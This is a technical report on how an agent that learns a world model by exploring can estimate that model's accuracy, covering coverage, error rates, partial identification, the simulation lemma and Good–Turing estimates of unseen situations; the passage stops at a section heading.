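# How an agent can estimate the accuracy of the world model it learned by exploring

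## The agent, the domain and the model it learns

A world model is an agent's set of predictions about the results of its actions. The agent may be a robot, a program or an animal. When it learns the model by exploring, it usually sees only part of the surroundings the model should describe, and it may be mistaken about some of what it sees. Statistics, machine learning and epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) all bear on whether the agent can tell, from its own experience alone, how accurate the model is.

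In *The Need for an Epistemology*, John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, describes a case in which an agent has much to lose if it misjudges the accuracy of its model. Writing for people who design planetary rovers, he asks them to imagine one on Mars that has driven two thirds of the way around a large mesa when a rock fall disables its solar panels and radio antenna. The sun is setting, and the rover has to reach its lander on battery power. It can't get there before dark by going back the way it came, so it must cross ground it has never seen. During its week on the planet, it has learned that parts of the surface are a powdery quicksand, which it can recognise from a distance by colour and texture. Sometimes it misses a patch, finds quicksand on three sides and has to back out. Colours are now harder to judge in the fading light, and floodlights would change how the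 sand looks and drain the battery. A sandstorm is also coming, which may drive the lander to a canyon for shelter. The rover estimates that the lander will probably still be at the landing site when it arrives, and it is right.

Pollock's lesson for the designers is that a clever planning algorithm alone would not have saved this rover. It also needed ways to get information that nobody could have built in before the mission, and to judge how far to rely on it. He adds that such information will always be "thin", in that what a real agent does not know will exceed what it does know by orders of magnitude. If only 300 yes-or-no facts bear on the rover's prospects, a complete table of probabilities would need an entry for every combination of them, or 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) in all. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

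The rover uses defeasible reasoning, which means that it draws provisional conclusions and withdraws them when it finds evidence against them. It assumes that sand it has not tested behaves like sand it has. If sand of a certain reddish colour is soft with probability 0.95, the rover gives the reddish patch ahead a 0.95 probability of being soft. Then it observes the patch's texture, and it knows that sand with this colour and texture is soft with probability only 0.6. It therefore changes its estimate to 0.6, which is based on more information about the patch.

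The rover's picture of Mars can be incomplete, because the rover has not observed some of the ground, or wrong, because it has misjudged ground it has observed. Pollock explains how an agent can keep reasoning despite both problems, but he does not ask how inaccurate the picture is as a whole. To measure that, we first need something to count.

### States, actions and situations

The usual way to get countable units is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. David Poole and Alan Mackworth define it in *Decision Processes*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. There is a set S of states the world can be in and a set A of actions the agent can take. A function P gives, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. For any given s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. (The full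 definition also has rewards, numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. They bear on what the agent should do, and one can judge its predictions of the next state without them.)

Poole and Mackworth's smallest example has two states, healthy and sick, and two actions, relax and party. A healthy person who parties stays healthy with probability 0.7. A sick person who parties recovers with probability 0.1.

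In this report, a *situation* is one state together with one action the agent could take in it. (The technical literature mostly uses "state–action pair".) The party example has four situations. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and the *domain* is everything the model is supposed to describe, which is all the situations and what follows in each.

"Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the present state and action. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a requirement on the description of the present state, which must include anything about the past that affects what comes next. The distance the rover drove this morning affects what happens this evening because driving drains the battery, so the state must include the remaining charge.

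In a *deterministic* domain, taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state, so P equals 1 for that state and 0 for all the others. One can then replace P with a function f, where f(s, a) is that next state.

Pollock did not believe planners of this type would work for his rover, because they require a complete set of probabilities, which no rover can have. This is a serious objection to having the agent plan with a full Markov decision process. But the process can still describe the domain from outside the agent, which is all that a measure of accuracy requires.

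### What the agent stores

In *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The term is now used even more loosely. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, a learned transition function that usually comes with a reward predictor, from a broad sense that includes general-purpose simulators that can support reasoning about cause and effect. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers apply the term to video predictors and even to predictive structure hidden inside large control networks, but it gives the standard form as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. The narrow sense is the right one for counting errors, so a world model here is the agent's stored predictions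 of what follows in each situation, and m(s, a) is the state the model predicts after action a in state s.

The simplest world model an agent can learn is a table. Sutton and Barto describe an algorithm, Dyna-Q, that uses one. Each time the agent tries an action in a state, the algorithm records the result in the entry for that state and action. It assumes that the same action in the same state will always have the same result. Entries for pairs the agent has never tried stay blank, and the algorithm plans using only the filled ones.

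*Coverage* is the share of the domain that the agent has itself observed. A *misdescription* is a prediction that does not match what the domain does, which in a deterministic domain means m(s, a) ≠ f(s, a). *Exploration*, in Sutton and Barto's sense, means trying actions that improve the model. It can fill blank entries in the model's table or correct wrong ones.

Planning with a learned model does not always expose the model's errors. Sutton and Barto report an experiment with a maze in which agents first learned a path around the left side of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters opened a shorter path on the right and left the old one as it was. Two of the three types of agent never took the shortcut. According to their models, there was no way through on the right, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to go there and discover it. The third type, which got a bonus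 for trying actions it had not tried for a long time, found the shortcut.

*World model*, an introductory page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of agents and how they reason), says that any useful definition of a world model should include some measure of error, since an agent typically cannot hold a perfect representation of the world it is part of. Whether accuracy over the whole domain is worth estimating depends on how much is known in advance about what the agent will do. Hou and colleagues hold that in robotics the quality of a prediction matters only so far as it is useful for action. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Modeling the World*, from an earlier edition of their textbook, observe that there is usually no best model apart from what the agent will do with it. This seems right for a machine with one fixed job, and its builders can reasonably ignore the places it will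 never visit. But an agent that cannot tell in advance which parts of its model it will need has a reason to care about the accuracy of all of them. The rover was in this position, since it did not know that morning which ground it would have to cross by nightfall.

### The examiner and the agent

The experimenters who built the maze could see the agents' mistake at once because they could compare the model with the true layout. An *examiner* is anyone who, like them, has both f and m and can go through the domain situation by situation, counting the mismatches. The agent has m and the history from which it built m, which is its record of what it did and observed. It cannot look up f, so it can only act again and add the result to its history.

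John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed a field of study around this difference in an unfinished paper, *Meta-epistemology in philosophy and artificial intelligence* (1985). The field would study how the structure of a world relates to what a knowledge-seeker inside it can find out about it. According to McCarthy, this depends on the seeker's opportunities to observe and act, the language in which it expresses its beliefs, its prior knowledge, and its rules for deriving new beliefs from old ones. He modeled the field on metamathematics, in which mathematicians prove theorems about what a formal system can prove. He hoped for similar theorems showing that, in a world with a given structure, a given kind of seeker will come to accept one fact but never another.

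McCarthy's best example is a physicist who lives in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Large patterns of cells can work as computers, so one of them could in principle run a program that does experiments and tries to discover the rule. We know the rule because we are outside the grid, but the pattern may not be able to find it. McCarthy suspected that a pattern whose language was tied too closely to its own measurements could not even state the rule. He had no proof of this, and he admitted that he had no theorems yet.

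Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a protocol called WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. An agent first explores a small grid world with no reward and no task, and can restart it any number of times. An examiner who has the world's complete program then changes the world in some way and sets a test. The agent may have to fill in a hidden part of a scene, identify when the rules changed, or plan how to reach a given arrangement of objects. The questions are about the environment as a whole, such as whether one state can be reached from another, so a record of a single run may not be enough to answer them. In 43 such worlds, 517 human participants did substantially better than the five AI models tested, and the researchers attributed the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs.

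The agent decides for itself when to stop exploring, and this part of the protocol matters more here than the scores. It knows what type of test is coming, but otherwise it must judge from its history alone whether its model is good enough. The examiner gives a verdict only after the agent has decided to stop.

### The warehouse example

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two positions. A robot explores a warehouse that is deterministic, never changes and contains 10,000 situations. The robot has taken 50,000 steps, one situation per step, and has met 7,000 different situations. It met 1,000 of them exactly once and 800 exactly twice. The remaining 5,200 account for 47,400 steps, an average of about nine visits each.

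The robot stores one prediction for every situation it has met, as in the Dyna-Q table. Of these 7,000 predictions, 350 are wrong because a sensor misread the result of the action. Among the 1,000 situations that the robot met only once, 200 predictions (one in five) are wrong, compared with 150 (one in forty) among the other 6,000. When the robot has met a situation only once, its log has no second reading to compare with the first.

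| Figure | Value | Can the robot read it off its log? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 50,000 | Yes |
| Different situations met | 7,000 | Yes |
| Situations met exactly once | 1,000 | Yes |
| Situations met exactly twice | 800 | Yes |
| Situations in the whole domain | 10,000 | No |
| Wrong predictions | 350 | No |
| Wrong predictions among situations met once | 200 | No |
| Wrong predictions among all other situations met | 150 | No |

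The example is simpler than any real warehouse. Sutton and Barto name three common reasons why a model goes wrong: the environment involves chance and the agent has seen too few samples, the agent has generalised badly from one case to another, or the environment has changed since the agent last observed it. None of these can happen here, so the sensor is the only source of error. The robot also always recognises its situation, and it never checks its reading of a result against what it finds on the next step.

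In the warehouse, the domain is what actually happens on the floor. The sensor stands between the floor and the log, so a misreading that ends up in the table misdescribes the domain. Sutton and Barto would usually count a robot's sensing hardware as part of its environment, because they draw the boundary of the agent at what it can change at will. By that definition, a misreading is part of the environment's behavior.

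The fifth row of the table departs from the textbooks. In *Reinforcement Learning* and the earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, the learning agent starts with the full set of possible states and actions and lacks only knowledge of their consequences and the rewards. A robot with such a list could divide 7,000 by 10,000 and know that its coverage is 70 percent. The warehouse robot has no such list, and neither does Pollock's rover or, probably, most agents sent to explore a place because it is unknown.

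An examiner with the whole table can work out the model's overall accuracy, which is the weighted share of the domain that it describes correctly. The robot has only the first four rows and the log they are based on. From these it has to work out how much of the warehouse it has not yet seen and how many of its 7,000 predictions are wrong. If it can only estimate both, it also has to decide whether it is justified in concluding that the model as a whole is true, that it is false, or neither.

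## Overall accuracy, and how gaps and errors combine

The examiner can find F, the overall accuracy of the robot's model, by counting the situations in which m(s, a) = f(s, a) and dividing by 10,000. If some situations matter more than others, the examiner gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and F is the total weight of the situations the model gets right. We start by counting every situation equally.

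The count has two parts, because the robot has observed some situations and not others. Let c be the coverage. Let e be the error rate where the robot has been, meaning the share of observed situations that the model misdescribes. Let g be the share of unseen situations for which the model's guess is right. Then

F = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)g

The first term covers what the robot has observed and recorded correctly, and the second covers what it has never observed but would predict correctly anyway.

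In the warehouse, c is 0.70 and e is 350/7,000, or 0.05. If the blank entries for the other 3,000 situations score zero, g is 0 and F = 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Most of the shortfall comes from the gaps. A perfect sensor would raise F only to 0.70, while visiting every situation with the same 5 percent error rate would raise it to 0.95.

A blank entry and a wrong one affect F equally, but the wrong one is more dangerous. The robot can look up which entries are blank and be careful there, while the 350 wrong entries look just like the right ones.

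### The range that the unseen situations leave open

Many world models have no blanks. A neural network produces a prediction for any input, and a table can fill its gaps with a rule, such as copying the entry for the most similar situation. If the warehouse robot used such a rule, g could be anything from 0 to 1, and the robot would have no observations to check it against. F would be 0.665 if every guess were wrong and 0.965 if every guess were right. The width of this range, 0.30, equals the unseen share and does not depend on e.

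Economists know this result from surveys, where the people who do not answer are like the robot's unseen situations. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the study of *partial identification*, which concerns quantities that the data confine to a range without fixing their exact value. If a researcher assumes nothing about the people who did not answer a survey, the share of the population with a given trait could be anywhere in a range as wide as the share of people who did not answer.

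Manski distinguishes this identification problem from statistical imprecision, because a larger sample reduces only the imprecision. The robot could take another five million steps through the same 7,000 situations and learn a great deal about e, but the range for F would still be 0.30 wide. Narrowing it requires either visiting new situations or making an assumption about them. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such ranges worst-case bounds because they contain every value consistent with the data without further assumptions.

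Worst-case bounds are safe but often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), in 1953 the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing data and gave them up because the results were so conservative. The usual remedy is to assume something about the missing cases. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) addresses a problem close to the robot's, estimating how well one way of behaving would do from data on another that never included some of the actions. Its simplest bounds come from assigning every missing action the lowest possible result, and then the highest. It also narrows the range by assuming smoothness, roughly that similar cases have similar results.

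The robot might make a stronger assumption, that its model is as accurate in the situations it has not met as in those it has. It would then set g to 0.95 and conclude that F is 0.95 too. Manski calls extrapolating on assumptions that one cannot defend "wishful extrapolation". Whether the name fits depends on why the robot has not met those 3,000 situations. If it has just not visited some aisles yet, and all the aisles have the same shelving, the assumption is reasonable. But if a steep ramp has kept it out of one end of the building, it has not met those situations precisely because they are different.

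The robot can't work out even the wide range, because it doesn't know how many situations there are. Suppose the examiner tells it that 6,650 of its entries are right and 350 are wrong. If there are N situations, F is at least 6,650/N and at most 1 − 350/N, so the robot needs N to calculate either bound.

| Situations in the domain | Coverage | Lowest possible F | Highest possible F |
|---|---|---|---|
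| 7,000 | 100% | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 0.665 | 0.965 |
| 20,000 | 35% | 0.333 | 0.983 |
| 100,000 | 7% | 0.067 | 0.997 |

As N grows, the lower bound falls towards 0 and the upper bound rises towards 1. So a robot that can't limit the size of the warehouse to some maximum can conclude almost nothing about F, even with the examiner's help on e. It needs either a limit on N or a different weighting of the situations, one that gives little weight to places it would rarely enter.

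### Counting situations or counting visits

An alternative is to weight each situation by how often the agent's own behavior leads to it. These weights are the agent's *visiting distribution*, and the robot's log gives a rough estimate of them.

By this measure the error rate is lower. The 200 wrong entries for situations the robot met once account for only 200 of its 50,000 steps. The other 6,000 situations account for 49,000 steps, and 2.5 percent of their entries are wrong. If those errors have nothing to do with how often the robot visits a situation, they account for 2.5 percent of 49,000 steps, or 1,225. That makes 1,425 steps out of 50,000, or about 2.9 percent, compared with 5 percent when every situation counts once. (The true figure is probably lower still. Even among the 6,000, one would expect the errors to fall mostly on situations with few visits.)

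Weighting by visits changes coverage much more. The chance that the robot's next step leads to a situation it has never met is only about 2 percent, estimated from the 1,000 situations it has met once. This makes c about 0.98 and F between 0.95 and 0.97. The same model is 66.5 percent accurate without the weighting, if blanks score nothing, and about 95 percent accurate with it.

An accuracy figure means little unless we know the weights behind it, and which weights are appropriate depends on what the robot will do next. The visiting distribution is appropriate if the robot goes on as before, but not if it has to go somewhere new, like Pollock's rover at sunset. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how finely the designers divide the domain. If they recorded positions in centimetres in one aisle and in metres everywhere else, that aisle would supply most of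 the situations and dominate F.

An experiment with a much larger model shows that the choice of weights can change which of two models ranks higher. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model to predict video of simulated tasks such as moving a robot arm or playing an arcade game. They then adapted it to ten tasks it had never seen, using 50 recordings of each. One version used recordings of expert control programs, and the other used recordings of people playing with a keyboard. They tested both versions on each kind of recording, and each test set amounts to a different set of weights. The score was the gain in picture accuracy, in decibels, over simply repeating the last frame. On test recordings of the experts, the version adapted to expert data scored slightly higher (2.64 against 2.20). On test recordings of human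 play, the version adapted to human data scored much higher (5.58 against 3.04).

### Thin observation and wrong descriptions

Coverage and error are not independent, although the formula has separate symbols for them. Of the robot's entries for situations it has met only once, 20 percent are wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

This means e can rise even when exploring improves the model, so e alone is a misleading measure of progress. Suppose the robot visits each of the 3,000 remaining situations once and misreads 20 percent of them. It adds 2,400 correct entries and 600 wrong ones to its model. The error rate e almost doubles, from 5 to 9.5 percent, while F rises from 0.665 to 0.905.

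Hansen and Wang tested whether the errors of large video-predicting models are concentrated where data are sparse. They assembled 427 hours of recordings from 210 simulated tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of them. They focused on hallucinations, in which the predicted video looks plausible but departs from what the simulator would do. In one maze, for example, the model could show the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of another maze from its training data. For four tasks, they mapped where the recorded agents or objects had been and compared this with a measure of hallucination. The hallucinations were concentrated at the rarely visited edges of the mapped areas.

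They also found three warning signs that don't require knowing the true outcome. A predicted frame is suspect if it changes when the model decodes it into a picture and re-encodes it, if the prediction keeps shifting during the last stages of its computation, or if repeated predictions from different random starting points disagree. On about 9,000 test sequences, each sign's rank correlation with the actual error was about 0.80 in absolute value. The signs scored between 0.87 and 0.94 at picking out tasks on which the model ignored the agent's actions or did no better than a frozen picture, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

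Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage, but some of their own figures complicate this. The number of frames recorded for a task, the crudest measure of how much the model has seen, scored only 0.60 and 0.53 on the same scale, hardly better than chance. The amount of movement in the scene scored 0.93 at identifying the tasks on which the model did no better than a frozen picture, about as well as the three warning signs. So the quantity of data explains little by itself, and some errors that seem to come from poor coverage may occur because fast scenes are hard to predict.

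The adaptation experiment is better evidence, because it kept the number of recordings fixed and varied what was in them. Before adaptation, the model's predictions for the ten new tasks were about 12.5 decibels worse than a frozen picture. After adaptation on 50 recordings per task, they were better than a frozen picture by 0.66 decibels when the controller did nothing in the recordings, 2.66 when it took random actions, and 3.89 when people played. Recordings that covered more of what could happen produced a more accurate model.

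The researchers also used the adapted models for planning. The model adapted on video of the controller doing nothing scored 0.163 on the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.276 for the unadapted model. Adaptation had made it far better at predicting video but worse for planning, presumably because the video showed so little of what actions do on those tasks. The exact numbers may not be reliable, because the planning scores come from only three attempts per task and all the data come from simulators without sensor noise.

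### Observing a rule without learning it

Coverage can also be high while the model is poor. In both the benchmark by Warrier and colleagues and the study of human players below, the researchers had each environment's source code, so they could count coverage in rules instead of situations. A rule such as "clicking a green block removes it" applies in many situations, so an agent that has learned it from one block can predict what will happen with the others. This is how a model gets a g well above zero.

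Warrier and colleagues measured what share of each grid world's rules had operated at least once while an agent explored. People averaged 92.5 percent. The five AI models, all released in 2025, ranged from 69.3 percent (Qwen3) to 82.5 percent (Claude 4 Sonnet). On the tests that followed, the models scored between 16 and 28 percent. They had plainly failed to learn much from rules that had operated while they explored, though the scores don't measure F, because a test can require long chains of correct predictions.

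For each AI model, the researchers also compared coverage with test score across the 43 environments. The correlations were positive but modest, from 0.29 to 0.40, and the lowest was not statistically significant. Even at 0.40, differences in coverage account for only about 16 percent of the variation in scores. Among people there was almost no correlation (0.019). The researchers attribute this to people having seen nearly every rule, so their coverage varied little.

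*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating what people observe from what they understand. The researchers asked people to talk aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids that come without instructions, and analysed 144 completed games by 64 players. They added detectors to the games' code to record when each mechanism first operated, and used a language model to judge from the players' words and actions when they first understood it. A manual check of 100 of these judgements found 97 correct.

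There were 1,825 cases, counting each main mechanism once for every player who reached the level that introduces it. The mechanism operated in 1,795 of them (98.4 percent), but the player showed signs of understanding it in only 1,425 (78.1 percent), a difference of 370 cases. The researchers found only 15 cases in which a player settled on a false account of a mechanism, and players later corrected 11 of those. Most of the shortfall was therefore closer to missing knowledge than to false belief, even though the players had seen the mechanisms operate.

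The real shortfall is probably smaller than 370 cases, since people do not say everything they know. This effect can be large, as the study's results for AI agents show. With one set of supporting software, GPT-6 Astra completed all 25 games, but its public records contained evidence that it understood 41.2 percent of the mechanisms. With another set, it completed 12 games, and its records contained evidence that it understood 77.5 percent. Counting only completed games has the opposite effect and makes the shortfall look smaller, because players who gave up had probably understood less.

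In 57 of the 1,425 cases (4 percent), the players also correctly guessed how a mechanism worked before it first operated. One player, for example, decided that a green square was the goal and headed for it before reaching one for the first time. Among the AI agents, the share was between 5.6 and 13.2 percent. Estimating g would also require a count of the wrong guesses, but these figures show that treating everything unseen as unknown can be too pessimistic.

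### Errors over many steps

An agent that plans has to predict many steps ahead, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. If the robot imagines a 20-step trip through the kinds of situation it usually meets, there is a 2.85 percent chance at each step that the table entry is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 predictions are right is 0.9715²⁰, or 0.56. There is also a 2 percent chance at each step that the robot meets a new situation, for which it has no entry. Including these gaps lowers the chance of predicting a single step correctly to 0.98 × 0.9715, or about 0.952, and the chance of predicting the whole trip correctly to 0.37.

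The 0.37 figure assumes that errors are independent. If the wrong entries are all in one aisle, most trips will avoid them, and the chance of a flawless prediction is higher. But after a wrong prediction, the robot's imagined position differs from its real one. The rest of the imagined trip may then pass through places the robot knows less well, where errors can be more frequent.

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), limits how much such errors can distort an agent's estimate of how well it will do. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration, which related the error in the agent's estimate to how often the agent had visited each situation.

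The lemma compares the true domain with a model that has the same states and actions. The agent follows a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions). Every step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. The *value* V of a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards, which is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). V̂ is the value according to the model.

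Suppose that in every state the model's reward is off by at most ε_R, and that the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state add up to at most ε_T. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where the model assigns too much and once where it assigns too little, so at most ε_T/2 of the probability is misplaced.

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. With R for the rewards and P for the table of transition probabilities under the policy, this gives one equation for the domain and one for the model:

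V = R + γPV

V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂

Subtracting the second from the first, and adding and subtracting γP̂V, gives

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The first term on the right is at most ε_R. In the second, at most ε_T/2 of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it from one state to another changes the value by at most 1/(1 − γ). The third term is γ times an average of the gaps in the next states, so it is at most γD. Therefore

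D ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead matter to the agent. The effect of errors in predicted rewards grows in proportion to this number, but the effect of errors in the predicted next state grows with its square. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this kind of quadratic growth as the reason some researchers let their agents imagine only short sequences of fewer than about 10 steps.

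Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma is too pessimistic. Its derivation allows the model to misplace a fresh ε_T/2 of the probability at every step, and over enough steps this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track the overlap, meaning the probability that the model and the domain place on the same states. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ of it is left after t steps. If the model misplaces at most 2.85 percent of the probability in every state, at least 0.56 is left after 20 steps. This is the same figure as for the robot's trip, but here it follows from a limit that holds in every state, with no need to assume independence. The improved bound is

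D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

Suppose γ = 0.99, so that no value can exceed 100, and the model has the rewards right but misplaces 2.85 percent of the probability. The original lemma allows an error of up to 282, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible value. The improved bound is 74. Lobel and Parr also prove that this bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, using an example with two states. In the true domain, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that has no reward and that it can never leave. The gap between the two values exactly equals the bound.

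Both versions need a limit on the error that holds in every state, and the warehouse model has no useful one. The warehouse is deterministic, so a wrong entry puts all the probability on the wrong state. If the policy reaches even one such entry, ε_T takes its maximum of 2, and the improved bound allows the model to be wrong about everything after the first step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma that is more useful for a model that is right in most places and completely wrong in a few. It replaces the worst error with the average error over the situations where the agent collected its data, and adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. The average error in the robot's recorded entries is small, about 2.9 percent per step. But the added term grows as the new policy differs more from the old one, and the purpose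 of planning is usually to find a better policy than the old one.

### How a planner uses a wrong model

A planner compares many possible plans and chooses the one that looks best in the model, so it is more likely to choose a plan that the model overrates. Suppose 100 locked doors in the warehouse would each shorten the robot's route to the loading bay if they were open, and the robot has a 2.5 percent chance of having recorded any one of them as open. If these errors are independent, the chance that the table contains at least one false shortcut is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. If it does, a planner looking for the shortest route will send the robot to a locked door, so an error rate of 2.5 percent per door gives the plan a failure rate of about 92 percent.

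Lobel and Parr give a limit on the resulting loss. Let π* be the best policy in the true domain and π̂ the policy that looks best in the model. The loss from following π̂ is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest value under the model. So the loss is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy's value plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen policy's value. The simulation lemma bounds each of these errors, so the loss is at most twice the lemma's bound for a single policy.

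An agent is more likely to correct an error that overrates an option than one that underrates it. When the robot arrives at a locked door that it had recorded as open, it takes another reading and can correct the entry. If it has recorded an open door as locked, it plans around the door, never takes another reading, and keeps the wrong entry. This is how agents in Sutton and Barto's maze missed the shortcut.

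A wrong model can therefore prevent the exploration that would correct it. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues describe this vicious circle in agents that learn to act largely from imagined sequences. The model predicts poorly outside its "knowledge boundary", their term for the region where it is reliable. These poor predictions lead the agent to explore in the wrong places and to learn from events that could not happen. The agent then collects worse data, and training on those data makes the model worse.

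To break the circle, the researchers trained five small predictors alongside the world model and used their disagreement as a sign that the agent was near the boundary. The agent got a bonus for going where the predictors disagreed. It also discarded an imagined sequence if, in at least a quarter of its states, the disagreement was more than two standard deviations above the average for that depth. Comparing with the average for each depth was necessary because disagreement rose steadily in all four sets of tasks as the imagined sequences got longer.

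In a driving simulator, the new agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the system it was built on. The bonus and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 separately, and the two together did best. On six control tasks, the new agent averaged 607.9 and DreamerV3 456.5. We would expect these results if the vicious circle is real and the method weakens it. However, the researchers chose the control tasks because DreamerV3 did much worse on them from images than from direct readings of the state, and the new agent's crashes in the driving simulator were more severe than DreamerV3's (3,064 against 2,449 on their measure). The researchers also compared rewards, not the models' accuracy over the domain, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate model.

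## Estimating how much of the domain is still unseen

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet came back from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect from two more years. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. Fisher alternately added and subtracted these numbers (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) and predicted 75 new species.

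Corbet's records gave indirect evidence of the species he had missed, because they showed how many he had caught only once. When many species are caught only once, luck largely determines which ones are caught at all, so others have probably been missed. If he had caught every species dozens of times, he would have had little reason to expect more.

The warehouse robot can reason in the same way. It has no list of all possible situations, but its log records 1,000 situations that it has met once and 800 that it has met twice.

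### The chance that the next step is new

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next situation the robot meets is one it has never met before. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a probability during the Second World War. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, the German navy's Enigma operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, which tended to fall open at the same pages. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

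The Good–Turing estimate is the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains it as a "leave-one-out" test. We remove one step from the log, treat it as the next step, and check whether its situation occurs anywhere else in the log. It looks new only if the robot met that situation exactly once. When we repeat this for all 50,000 steps, 1,000 of them look new, so the estimate is 1,000/50,000, or 2 percent.

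A little algebra shows how accurate this is on average. Suppose that each of n steps is an independent draw from the same visiting distribution, and let p be the probability that a step leads to a particular situation. That situation is still unseen after n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected missing mass M₀ is therefore

E[M₀] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all situations. The robot meets the situation exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. So if f₁ is the number of situations it has met once,

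E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ by a factor of 1 − p, because the leave-one-out test uses a log that is one step shorter than the real one. Subtracting the first sum from the second gives Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is never negative and never more than 1/n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 0.002 percentage points in the robot's case. The calculation doesn't require the number of situations in the domain, so a robot can use it without a list of them.

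Good–Turing uses only f₁, but the log also contains the other counts, which might improve the estimate. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that the expected missing mass is an alternating sum of terms based on the expected numbers of things seen once, twice, three times and so on, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Good–Turing is the first term. For the robot, the second term is 800 divided by the number of pairs of steps, or about 0.0000006. An estimator that uses every term is almost unbiased but varies too much from sample to sample to be practical. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to search for better combinations, and the ones it found had roughly 80 percent of Good–Turing's mean squared error.

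An estimate can be right on average and still be well off for a particular log. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

M₀ ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 50,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.041, so the robot can be 95 percent confident that the missing mass is at most about 6.1 percent. This bound holds for any visiting distribution and any number of situations, provided the steps are independent. To halve the second term, the robot has to take four times as many steps. McAllester and Schapire's two-sided bound is much looser. For this log, it allows an error of 39 percentage points in either direction, so it doesn't rule out a missing mass of zero.

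A margin of error in percentage points also doesn't help an agent that needs to know whether its chance of meeting something new is one in a thousand or one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator can get this chance right in relative terms for every distribution, however long the sample.

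### Why 2 percent and 30 percent are both right

The robot has never met 3,000 of the 10,000 situations, or 30 percent, but it has only about a 2 percent chance of meeting one of them on its next step because they are rare. If the 3,000 have a combined probability of 0.02, each comes up on average once in 150,000 steps. The robot has met the other 7,000 because they are more common, each coming up on average once in about 7,100 steps.

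The robot can test the 2 percent figure by counting the new situations it meets in the next 1,000 steps. It should meet about 20, and if it meets 200, one of the assumptions is wrong. It can't test the 30 percent figure this way, because most of the unseen situations won't come up in any reasonable number of steps.

### How many situations are missing

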